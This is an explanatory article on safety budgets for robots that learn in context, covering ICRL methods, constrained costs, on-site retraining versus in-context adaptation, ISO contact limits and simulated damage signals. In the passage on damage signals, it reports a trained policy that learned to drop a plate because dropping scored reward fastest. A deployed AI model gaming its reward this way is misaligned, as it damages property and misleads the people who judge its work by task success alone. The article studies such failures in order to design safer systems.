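# Safety of robots that learn in context: setting, enforcing and supervising a safety budget

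## How a robot learns in context, and what a safety budget is

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is machine learning in which a neural network gets better at a task by trial and error while its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay fixed. The network's input includes a record of what the system observed, what it did and what followed. This record grows with every step, and the network's next action depends on both the record and the present situation. A robot with such a network can keep learning after release, in places its makers never saw. Some of its trials will fail, and a failed trial in a warehouse can break goods or injure someone. A safety budget is a cap, chosen by the user, on the harm or danger the robot may cause in one attempt at its task.

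### Changing the weights or extending the context

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward. At each time step $t$ the agent, in state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$, receives a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$, and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, $\pi$. One attempt at the task, from start to reset, is an episode $\tau$, and the sum of its rewards is the return, $G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t$. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. In most modern work the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$, and learning adjusts $\theta$ so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. This takes a lot of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, pointed out that the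 leading systems of the time needed nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari video game, while a human player needed two hours.

An ordinary policy has the form $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$. Once the weights are frozen, the same state always produces the same probabilities over actions, however often the robot has failed there before. To improve it, an engineer has to collect data and train the network again. ICRL gives the policy a second input. In the notation of Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*,

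$$A_t^k \sim \pi_{\theta_*}(\,\cdot \mid S_t^k, H_t^k), \qquad H_t^k = (\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{k-1},\tau_k^t).$$

Here $k$ counts the episodes, $\theta_*$ is the frozen weights, and $H_t^k$ is the context, which contains all the finished episodes plus the current one so far. The same state with a different history can now lead to a different action. The robot's computer only has to run the network, not train it.

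*In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes fine-tuning from in-context learning by where new evidence goes. Fine-tuning writes it into the weights, while in-context learning supplies it when the robot makes a decision. Where a lesson is stored also determines how long it lasts and what it takes to erase it. The survey covers context from people, such as demonstrations and corrections, and context from the robot's own experience. An assembly robot can find out from contact that a joint is tighter than usual, but it may need a demonstration to learn in which order its owner wants the parts. ICRL relies on the robot's own experience.

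### Three runs in one aisle

Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm has to fetch boxes from a storage aisle unlike any in its training. It works in five-minute runs, called episodes, and completes twelve an hour. All its episodes in this aisle make up one deployment. The robot keeps its context until the operator clears it at the end of the deployment.

The context is empty when the first run starts. The robot reaches straight for a box, and its gripper hits a crossbar that is lower than those on the racks it trained with. It backs off, tries from the left and gets the box out. By the end of the run it has fetched two boxes. In the second run it comes to the same rack, but its network's input now includes the collision and the success that followed, and the approach from the left has become the more probable action. It fetches five boxes, although its wheels slip on a smooth patch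 of floor at the far end. In the third run it goes to the left immediately, slows down before the smooth patch and fetches eight. The network's weights are exactly the same after the third run as they were before the first. If the operator cleared the context now, the robot would probably hit the crossbar again.

Duan and colleagues measured learning in context in a simpler case, a network that steered through simulated mazes from camera images. Each maze stayed the same for several episodes. In small mazes, the network's successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, although its weights did not change. The averages for the next three episodes were 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9. The gain then partly faded, perhaps because training had never gone beyond two episodes per maze. The network sometimes searched again for a target it had already found. More context usually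 helped but was not guaranteed to. The second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of mazes larger than any in training. All these figures come from the best of several training runs, which differed greatly from one another.

### Two ways to train such a policy

The idea predates its name. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) traces it to 2001 work by Hochreiter and colleagues on recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Those networks received the correct answer to the previous question as an extra input, and after training they could learn a new function while their weights stayed fixed. In 2016, Duan's group and Wang's group both replaced the correct answer with a reward.

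RL² trains a network directly by reinforcement learning over many tasks. The training program draws a task at random and lets the network attempt it for a fixed number of episodes. At every step the network receives the state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its internal state carries over from one episode to the next, and the program resets it before the next task. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the whole series of episodes, not over each one separately, so a network that spends part of its first episode searching can make up the lost reward in later episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the pressure to explore as implicit in this objective, so exploration needs no separate reward.

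Wang's group tested its version on a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. With the learning rate at zero, the trained network did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for the problem, but worse than the Gittins index, the optimal method. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the record of outcomes.

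The other route is imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, gave ICRL its name and trained a network to copy a learning algorithm at work. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many tasks and saved every step, from the first clumsy attempts to the last competent ones. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict each action from the history before it. The training minimises

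$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\!\left(A=a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $n$ runs over the tasks, $h$ is the history and $o$ the current observation. Actions late in a saved history are better than early ones. To predict them well, the network has to produce behaviour somewhat better than the behaviour in its context, and if it does this again and again on a new task, it improves.

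Two checks support this account. The same kind of network, trained only on the actions of finished experts, failed to learn in context in most of the test environments because its data contained no examples of improvement. Near-optimal learning appeared only when the context covered two to four episodes. That requirement is hard to meet for a robot, whose episodes can be much longer than those in the tests. An episode in the Dark Room, a test environment with a nine-by-nine grid and an invisible goal, lasts 20 steps. The warehouse robot, at ten decisions a second, would produce 3,000 steps in a single run and 12,000 in four. Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation of their method.

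### Is there a learning algorithm inside the network?

The usual explanation for this is that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in its forward pass, the single sweep of computation from input to output. The network might instead just recognise which training task the new one resembles and act as it would in that task. Moeini and colleagues think that most older methods without weight updates work largely this way. The difference matters for the warehouse robot because recognition is little help in an aisle unlike anything in its training.

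Laskin's group tested this with a ten-armed version of the slot-machine problem. In training, the rewards lay under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time; in the test, they lay under even-numbered ones. A network that could only fall back on its training tasks should have kept to the odd arms. Algorithm distillation did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated, while RL² did worse on this reversed problem. This is evidence of real learning in the forward pass, but it comes from a toy problem and a network trained only to imitate a learning algorithm.

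It is more surprising that direct reinforcement learning should produce such an algorithm. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified transformer that estimates the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward to expect from there on. Earlier work had shown that, with certain weights, each layer of this network carries out one step of temporal-difference learning, a classic method:

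$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \left(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^{\top}\phi_{i+1} - w_l^{\top}\phi_i\right)\phi_i .$$

Here $l$ numbers the layers, $\phi_i$ describes the $i$-th state in the context, $w_l^{\top}\phi_i$ is the current estimate of that state's value and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Each step moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The new proof shows that these weights are among the global minima of the training loss, and that the error of the estimates vanishes as the number of layers grows without limit. It does not show that training always finds these weights. The network in the proof only predicts values and does not choose actions.

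Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, construct weights with which a simplified transformer block carries out SARSA and actor-critic updates, two standard ways to improve a policy for choosing actions. They prove that training converges to suitable weights if it starts close enough to them. But they train the network to mimic a teacher, and their experiments use small, randomly generated tasks. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined a transformer that had learned to solve planning tasks modelled on rodent behaviour. The network stored intermediate results in its memory of past steps and used them when choosing actions, and Fang found no standard algorithm in it.

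The hypothesis therefore has decent support if it means only that some learning procedure runs inside the network. Nobody knows which procedure a large robot policy runs, so a safety case for such a robot has to rest on the robot's measured behaviour rather than on the guarantees of a textbook algorithm.

### Cost, safety budget and remaining budget

Reward alone is a poor way to express danger. If a collision merely subtracts points, enough fetched boxes will make up for it. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) therefore keeps two accounts. After each action the robot receives a reward and also a cost, $C_{t+1} = c(S_t, A_t)$, a number that measures harm or danger. The cost of an episode is $G_c(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t$. The safety budget $\delta$ limits it, and Moeini and colleagues state the problem for ICRL as

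$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k .$$

The robot should collect as much reward as it can over all $K$ episodes while keeping the expected cost of each episode within the budget.

The budget limits only the expected cost, so a single run can go far over it. Suppose each contact with a warehouse rack has a cost of 1 and the budget is 2 per run. In nine aisles out of ten, the robot makes no contact on its first run, but in the tenth it hits the racks 20 times. The expected cost is 2, so the policy meets the constraint, even though one run in ten reaches ten times the budget. The budget also resets with each run. At twelve runs an hour, a budget of 2 permits an expected 24 contacts an hour, which may be more than the user intended.

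Within a run the useful quantity is the remaining budget, the safety budget less the cost so far:

$$b_t = \delta - \sum_{i=1}^{t} C_i .$$

After one contact, the warehouse robot has one left in its budget. If the policy also receives $b_t$ as an input, it can take more care as the number shrinks. Moeini's group uses the cost-to-go, which is the total cost still to come in the episode. They set it to $\delta$ at the start, so it equals the remaining budget from then on. The user can then change how cautious the robot is by entering a different starting value, without retraining. Moeini (2025) reports in *Test-Time Exploration With Safety Constraints*, the master's thesis on the same work, that a higher budget made the agent more aggressive and a lower one more conservative. The experiments with SCARED, the group's training method, took place in simulation.

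### Why the budget has to hold from the first run

The phrase "for every $k$" in the constraint sets this problem apart from ordinary safe reinforcement learning. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator can let it crash any number of times, provided that the finished policy behaves well. With ICRL, the robot does part of its learning on site, so any crashes during that learning happen among real racks and people. Ten reckless runs there do damage even if the policy is careful afterward.

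The early runs are also the most likely to go wrong, because the robot knows least about the aisle then. An objective that adds up reward over the whole deployment also favours exploring at the start, when the robot has the most time left to use what it learns. The robot can learn some of what it needs only by using up part of its safety budget. In one test environment built by Moeini's group, a nine-by-nine grid contains 25 obstacles and the agent can perceive only its own position, so it finds an obstacle by stepping on it. A warehouse robot has cameras and will see most racks before it touches them, but it may get no warning of a slippery floor or an unstable stack of boxes. If the robot needs six runs to get used to an aisle, it spends half of its first hour there learning, and it has to start again in the next aisle once the operator has cleared the context.

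## Deciding whether to retrain the robot, freeze it or let it adapt in context

When the warehouse robot moves to a new aisle, its operators can freeze its policy and give it no record of earlier runs, train it further on site, or let it adapt in context. Recent results on real robots show that retraining on site is practical for some jobs but not others, although work on in-context methods often starts from the claim that it is impractical.

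A frozen policy requires the least from the site because it needs no new data, no training time and no computer beyond the one that runs it. The tests its makers did before release remain valid as long as the site resembles the test conditions, but new sites often don't. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5, a pretrained robot policy, succeeded in 96.9% of attempts at a set of simulated tabletop tasks with the usual layouts, but in 20.8% once the objects had swapped places. With a frozen policy, the warehouse robot would keep hitting the low crossbar until someone stopped it, so the labour saved on training would go into answering calls for help.

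### Updating the weights on site

*VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to avoid weight updates after release. Collecting enough attempts takes tens of minutes to hours and a lot of human effort, engineers usually have to tune the training settings for each task, and every site needs its own update. The time estimate is about right, but collection now takes less human effort.

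In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms to insert plugs, hang objects on hooks and pull open a drawer. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces the person who normally supervises training with rules built on one recorded demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point in a window that slides along the recorded path, a motion planner brings it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays the recorded movement from there. Once the robot has completed an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the rules switch off and it practises without intervention. The robots succeeded in all 50 test episodes on each of the six tasks. Training took 8 minutes for each of the two plugs, 25 to 35 minutes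 for each of the three hanging tasks and 45 minutes for the drawer. HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which a person steps in during training, took 6 to 70 minutes on the same tasks.

These skills are narrow. In the main experiments, the objects started in the same place every time. In the one test with varied positions, the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 cm while the socket stayed fixed. People still had to label the outcomes of the attempts and choose the recovery points.

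An assembly station that will insert the same plug for a year can easily spare 8 minutes for training. The warehouse robot may spend only an hour in an aisle, and a training session of 25 to 45 minutes would take up five to nine of its twelve runs. Liu's six skills took 154 minutes to train in total, so training all six at each of twenty sites would take more than 51 hours of robot time. Retraining may well be the best choice for one long job at one station, but it is impractical for short jobs and for large numbers of differing sites, and it is impossible where the robot has no access to a training computer.

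The training computer can be modest. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, fine-tuned a jumping policy on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with one workstation and a consumer graphics card. They also used a motion-capture system to measure the robot's position and speed, which is harder to find in a warehouse. SLowRL adds a small correction to each layer of the network and trains only that:

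$$h = W_0x + BAx .$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $h$ is its output before the activation function, and $W_0$ holds the frozen original weights. $B$ is a single column of numbers and $A$ a single row, so SLowRL trains about 99% fewer weights than full fine-tuning. Because $B$ starts at zero, the robot at first behaves exactly as it did before. SLowRL raised the mean reward for the jump from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes on the real robot, while full fine-tuning levelled off near −15.

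A robot that learns to jump by trial and error will sometimes fall. SLowRL checks the robot's state at every time step, and if the body is about to tilt past a set limit, a safety trigger passes control to a recovery policy that returns the robot to a stable stance. Daneshmand's group trained the recovery policy in simulation with varied mass, friction and outside pushes. While learning the jump, full fine-tuning averaged 69 failures without these safeguards and 17.5 with them, and SLowRL averaged 2. For trotting, the averages were 14.25, 7.5 and 0. Daneshmand and colleagues also write that SLowRL had no failures, which contradicts their figure for the jump. They don't specify whether the failures happened in simulation or on the real robot.

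Recovery policies can fail. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a simulation-only follow-up, cut the number of training falls by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with a standard algorithm. On one of its three simulated robots, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions still ended in a fall. Someone also has to decide in advance which states count as safe. The SLowRL team found that safe regions learned in simulation often did not match the real robot, so they defined one by hand and tested it only on flat ground.

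### Old skills and old test results

Training on data from a new site can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, because it changes weights that those skills also depend on and the new data does nothing to restore them. A warehouse robot that has practised for an hour in narrow aisles might become worse at unloading trucks, and nobody would know until it next had to unload one. Engineers can mix old training data into the new, which takes more computing, or freeze most of the network. SLowRL's frozen weights make the change reversible, since removing $BA$ restores the original policy exactly. While the correction is active, however, it alters every layer, and Daneshmand's experiments measure the skill being trained but not the correction's effect on other skills.

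A weight update also produces a policy that nobody has tested. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, that judging any such change takes repeated trials under noisy conditions, which is slow on real hardware. Testing can take far longer than training. Fifty test runs of five minutes each would occupy the warehouse robot for more than four hours, and even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

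### In-context learning on a real arm

VLRLA is a way to add in-context reinforcement learning to an existing vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The version that Shi and colleagues used on real robots starts from π0.5 and keeps both of its main parts frozen. One part encodes the images and the instruction as an internal representation $z_t$. The other, called the action expert, turns that representation into a short sequence of movements. Between them sits a small trainable network, the bridge:

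$$(M_t, \Delta z_t) = f_\theta\left(q_t, z_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1} \mid M_{t-1}\right), \qquad z'_t = z_t + \Delta z_t .$$

The bridge receives the current state $q_t$ of the robot's joints and gripper, the previous movements $a_{t-1}$, their reward $r_{t-1}$, a flag $d_{t-1}$ that marks the end of an episode, and its own memory $M_{t-1}$. It updates the memory and computes a correction $\Delta z_t$, and the action expert then works from the corrected $z'_t$. After training, the bridge's weights are fixed as well, and only the memory changes on site.

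Shi and colleagues trained the bridge by algorithm distillation. In simulation, they took the histories of improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning. For the real arm, they recorded episodes in four stages, with people controlling none of the episode, then the first third, then two thirds, then all of it. The success rate rose from 35% in the first stage to 56%, 81% and 93% in the later ones. They made each training history by putting one episode from each stage in order.

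The simulated test covered 12 two-armed tasks with 128 random set-ups each. Shi's group compared VLRLA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that updated the weights of the same base model and needed eight data-centre GPUs. The average success rate was 50.9% for the base model, 60.0% for GRPO and 63.4% for VLRLA. On the six tasks absent from VLRLA's training, GRPO reached 60.8% and VLRLA 60.6%, a difference of about two attempts in 768. VLRLA's overall lead comes from one task, in which the robot passes a microphone from one hand to the other. VLRLA succeeded there in 78.9% of attempts, while GRPO succeeded in 32.8%, below the base model's 38.3%. Without that task, GRPO would be slightly ahead, with 62.5% against 61.9%. In-context adaptation therefore roughly matched weight updates in this test, which is a good result for a method that needs no training on the new task. The computing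 is instead done beforehand in the laboratory, where Shi's group also used eight GPUs to produce the simulated learning histories.

The researchers used a simpler version of VLRLA to check where the gains came from. When they erased its memory of earlier attempts, its success rate stayed near zero. When they repeatedly gave it the record of the first episode, its success rate rose once and then stayed level, so continued improvement depended on new experience.

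In the real task, an arm had to put a fruit into a bowl or onto a plate. Each fruit had 15 runs of four episodes, and memory carried over between episodes. The last row of the table combines the three fruits.

| Success rate | Frozen π0.5 | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 46.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Starfruit | 40.0% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
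| Grape | 53.3% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| All fruit | 46.7% | 42.2% | 48.9% | 60.0% | 62.2% |

For apple and starfruit, the robot started out worse than the frozen policy it was meant to improve on. With starfruit, it succeeded 4 times out of 15 in the first episode, against 6 out of 15 for the frozen policy, and 10 out of 15 in the fourth. The dip could be chance, because 4 successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 52%. But there is also a reason to expect a dip, since with an empty context the network imitates the start of its training histories, and those episodes failed about two times in three. Shi and colleagues mention the dip without explaining it, and nobody seems to have tested whether better first episodes in the training data would remove it.

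Because of the dip, adaptation helps only if the job lasts long enough. Across all 15 runs, VLRLA placed 11 starfruit over two episodes and 20 over three. At its measured rate, the frozen policy would place 12 and 18. Someone with only one or two starfruit to move would do slightly better with the frozen policy.

The arm also did better than the frozen policy in 25 runs with a red pepper and a metal pot, neither of which was in the training data. Shi and colleagues set no safety budget. They report success rates for all these experiments but not collisions, contact forces or damage, so it is unknown how roughly the failed attempts ended.

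### The choices side by side

| | Frozen policy | Weight updates on site | Adaptation in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the site | None | Practice attempts, often with demonstrations | The robot's own attempts and their rewards |
| Time to improve | No improvement | 8 to 45 minutes per skill with AutoSERL | Two to four episodes in the fruit task |
| Computing on site | Enough to run the policy | A training computer, or a connection to one | Enough to run the policy and its memory |
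| Human labour | Help after each failure the robot cannot resolve | Demonstrations, labels, resets, supervision | Scoring, resets and supervision, plus training histories made in advance |
| Forgetting | None | A real risk, smaller if most weights stay frozen | Old weights stay intact, but new lessons disappear with the context |
| Validation | Again if the site differs from the test conditions | Again after each update | Before release, with many different contexts |

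If a policy adapts in context, testing it with an empty context shows how it behaves in its first episode but gives little evidence about its tenth, when it acts on a record its testers have never seen. However, clearing the context immediately returns the robot to a known starting point. This is harder after full fine-tuning unless someone has kept a copy of the old weights.

### Exploration and its physical cost

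A robot that adapts in context doesn't need retraining, but it still has to explore. In another of Shi's experiments, the robot was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but the table held a green plate and a yellow one, and only the reward revealed which was right. No policy could do better than guess in the first episode. Over 44 runs, success rose once the robot had received its first reward. Choosing the wrong plate is harmless, but a wrong guess about a stack of boxes could do harm.

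General-purpose language models need physical trials too. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled a two-armed robot with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without changing the model's weights. They call this context-space adaptation, because only the model's input changes. Their system, LEXP, keeps a history of actions and outcomes, extracts lessons from it and stores each lesson with the conditions under which it applies. Across 12 tasks with three trials each, the model succeeded in 2 of 36 trials without memory, 19 with the history alone and 23 with LEXP. The comparison with no memory exaggerates the benefit of memory, because a model without it has no record of even its last movement. LEXP succeeded in only four more trials than the history alone.

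A stored lesson can save a lot of time. In one task, the robot had to move bread with tongs whose tips its camera could not see properly. It took 333 seconds before it moved to get a better view in the first episode, but only 88 and 83 seconds in the next two. The benefit depends on the model, however. On three tasks with small objects, memory raised Astra's successes from 0 to 8 out of 9, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 1 to 0.

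The clearest examples of the physical risks of learning by trial and error come from Huang and colleagues. In their system, RAX, a language model with fixed weights explores a task, keeps notes and writes programs to control the robot. RAX uses the same trial and error as ICRL, but it is not ICRL in the strict sense because much of what it learns is stored in program files. During one household task, the model added a check for free space before every turn of the base only after the wheeled robot had collided with a cabinet. In another task, a banana released from a level gripper touched the top of an air fryer, and the model found a tilted grip that avoided this. Both lessons were useful, and the robot could learn them this way because the contact was with furniture and fruit, but the collision could have hurt a person standing beside the cabinet.

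Overloads are easier to catch in advance. Control software that the model cannot modify checks every movement command against limits on workspace, joint angles and collisions between the robot's own parts. On the wheeled robot, it also checks the load on the joints. If a command would break a limit, the software rejects it before the robot moves and reports which limit it would have broken, so the model can learn about an overload without causing one. The limits that Huang and colleagues list do not include contact with furniture, which may be why the cabinet was not protected. An operator also has to enable motion and can halt the robot immediately.

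Exploration takes time even when nothing breaks. In simulation, RAX's success rate at plugging in a charger rose from 26% after 4 exploration episodes to 94% after 8, but its score at making toast with randomly placed objects reached only 47.2% after 64. In a separate toast experiment, a single agent took 14.2 hours to complete 32 episodes. On the real robots, a person had to reset the scene between trials, so 64 episodes would interrupt someone's work dozens of times.

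### When to freeze the policy and call a person

The case for freezing the policy is clearest when one failed attempt could injure someone or cause irreversible damage, and no limit outside the policy prevents this. The robot would learn from the failure only after the harm was done. The starfruit figures suggest that freezing also suits short jobs, since a robot that makes only one or two attempts may make them all in the early part of the learning curve, where it does worse. Adaptation also has little to add when the frozen policy already works well. In Shi's simulations, π0.5 placed an empty cup correctly in 93.0% of attempts, and adaptation added 4.7 percentage points.

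Adaptation in context needs a trustworthy score for each attempt. If neither a sensor nor a person can provide one, the robot may repeat an action that only looked successful. Adaptation also helps only when more information would solve the problem. Zeng's robot never managed to fold a towel or sweep, with or without memory, so having a person fold the towel after the first failure avoids further failed attempts.

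If a person can be present only for the start of a job, the robot can explore under supervision, after which the operator stops adding to its context and keeps what is there. Shi and colleagues found that starting later simulated runs of the same task with a saved history raised success from about 55% to 70% when adjusting a bottle, and from about 65% to 85% when placing a cup. But the saved history has to suit the new place. For example, a habit of reaching from the left could be wrong in an aisle with a pillar on that side.

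Calling a person only works if the robot stops. When perception or planning fails, RAX's finished programs interrupt themselves and hand control back to the language model. An ordinary frozen policy has no rule for stopping and keeps producing movements whether or not they work, so the warehouse operator has to add one outside the policy. For example, the robot could halt and call for help after its second contact with the same rack.

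## Turning hazards into costs, limits and a budget

An operator who halts the warehouse robot after its second contact with a rack is already counting one kind of harm, but a safety budget has to account for others too. Before release, someone has to list the ways the robot can do harm, sort them by severity and reversibility, find a sensor to detect each one, assign costs and choose a budget. Some hazards should be taken off the list during this process because no budget should cover them.

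### Sorting the hazards

The list depends on the load and the site as much as on the robot. The ISO standard *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which is a more dangerous load than a large box of paper tissues. For the same reason, a carton of drain cleaner and a carton of tissues need separate entries in the warehouse's list.

Reversibility matters because the robot learns by failing. Zhou and colleagues point out that a software agent can rerun or roll back a failed trial but a robot cannot, and that many physical interactions risk irreversible outcomes, including harm to people nearby. For a budget, the useful test is whether someone can put the damage right. The owner of a shattered jar can buy another, but a crushed hand may never recover.

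For the warehouse robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Likely result | Can someone put it right? | Possible sensor | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper brushes a rack | Scraped paint | Yes, cheaply | Force sensor in the wrist | Cost of 1 |
| Robot drops an item | Broken goods | Yes, by replacing them | Sudden fall in the load on the arm | Cost of 5 |
| Arm strikes or traps a person | Injury | Perhaps not | Person detector, joint torque sensors | Hard limits on force and speed |
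| Robot pulls a stack over | Serious injury or death if someone is close | No | No dependable one | Hard limit on space: nobody in the aisle |

The rows depend on one another. A cost of 5 is reasonable for a box that falls on an empty floor but not for one that falls on a foot, so this cost assumes that a hard limit keeps people away from raised loads. A hazard that no sensor reliably detects cannot go into the budget, because the robot would receive a cost of zero each time it happened. Engineers have to design such a hazard out or put a hard limit on it. They also need a separate search for hazards missing from the list.

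### Limits on force and speed

A hard limit applies no matter how much reward the robot could gain by breaking it, and something outside the learned policy has to enforce it. For industrial robots, these limits currently come from ISO 10218, which was revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the load and the workplace. Part 2 now contains most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safe sharing depends on the whole application, not just the robot.

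The standard allows some contact with people. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, it sets separate limits for transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, and quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot. Both types have limits on pressure, which matter most at sharp edges, and on force, which matter most for broad contact with the robot's arm. Some of the research behind such limits comes from Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes a search for injury data and a study with the University of Mainz that used a small plunger to map pain thresholds across the body.

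Part 2 lists its contact limits in an "informative" annex, ISO's term for one that gives guidance rather than requirements. Its annex on the separation distance between robot and person is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it.

Part 1 also defines a class of robots too weak and slow to need much protection. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a Class I robot as having moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of 250 mm per second at the tool and a maximum force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The robot must be physically unable to exceed these limits, even without safety software. In the Mainz study, 50 newtons is below the onset of pain for every area of the body.

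The warehouse robot will almost certainly be in Class II, because its moving base counts towards its mass. It is strong enough to injure someone, so its safety depends on functions that monitor and restrict it. Ferraro and colleagues report that such a function can qualify if its probability of dangerous failure is below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. Nobody could establish that rate for a learned policy by running it, because even a test with no failures would have to last about 6.8 million hours to give 95% confidence. This is a strong reason to leave the protection of people to simple components that engineers can analyse part by part.

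Part 2 covers warehouses, but it excludes the movement hazards of a robot arm on a mobile platform, so this robot's owner needs another standard for those. It is also written for sites where the public stays out and the people near the robot are working adults, so a shop or a care home cannot simply adopt its limits.

### Producing a cost signal

A policy can learn to respond to costs only if it encounters them in training. Most robot simulators record whether the task succeeded, but not what broke along the way. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for two widely used simulators that computes damage from contact forces, temperature and liquids. The robot and every object start with a health of 100, which damage reduces. An object made of several parts has the health of its most damaged part.

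For mechanical damage, the software splits the contact forces on a part in two at every step. $F_\parallel$ is the total force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which is large when something hits it or it falls. $F_\perp$ is the rest, which is large when something squeezes it. The damage $d$ is then

$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp, \qquad d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0).$$

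The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to knocks and to squeezing, $\mathcal{E}$ is the load it can bear unharmed, and $\Lambda$ determines how fast damage builds up beyond that. For a wineglass, Balaji and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\mathcal{E} = 15$ and $\Lambda = 100$. If $F_\parallel$ is 12 and $F_\perp$ is 8, the load is 16, 1 above the threshold, and the glass loses all 100 points in a single step. The same forces don't damage a box of crackers, whose threshold is 200. Heat and liquid are modeled the same way. A laptop, for example, loses health when its temperature passes 50 degrees or more than 20 particles of simulated liquid touch it.

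The add-on revealed a large gap between how often a robot finished a task and how often it finished safely. Balaji's group tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, on eight household tasks without further training. Averaged over the tasks, it succeeded in 60% of attempts but succeeded without damage in only 11%. In one simulator it opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in 4%, a difference that would not appear in a test that recorded only success.

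The damage signal also helped train safer policies. Balaji and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the damage from the reward and counted a success as safe if every object kept a health above 95. Safe success rose from 13% to 33% for a policy that put a cereal box on a shelf among fragile bottles, and from 20% to 100% for one that moved a cup of water. A robot that had to set down a plate learned to drop it when rewarded only for the task, because dropping was the quickest way to bring the plate closer to the target. It almost never finished safely, but with the penalty over 80% of its attempts were safe.

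Some of the benefit carried over to a real arm. The group trained one policy on human demonstrations recorded without any display of damage. For the second, they took a larger set of demonstrations and removed every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy made 20 attempts, 10 at shelving the cereal box and 10 at pouring water near a laptop. The first policy behaved unsafely in 15 attempts, for instance by spilling water on the laptop, and the second in 3. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few attempts, the second policy's true rate of unsafe behavior could be as high as about 38%. Neither policy learned in context or had a safety budget.

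The cost signal itself is harder to transfer to a real robot. The simulator provides the force on every part of every object, but real hardware can't, so the researchers judged safety from visible results. A robot that learns in context needs to receive its costs while it works. The warehouse robot's wrist sensor can detect a knock against a rack but not damage to the jars inside the box. If training assigns costs to damage that the real sensors cannot detect, the policy will learn to rely on signals it never receives on site. Engineers can avoid this by assigning costs in simulation only to events that the robot's own sensors would detect, and by handling the rest outside the budget.

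Someone also has to decide when one event ends and the next begins. OOPSIEVERSE adds damage at every step, which makes sense for an egg because a longer squeeze does more harm. But if the warehouse robot makes ten decisions per second and leans on a rack for three seconds, adding 1 at every decision would give that single contact a cost of 30. The cost of 1 in the table therefore has to apply to a whole contact, from first touch to release.

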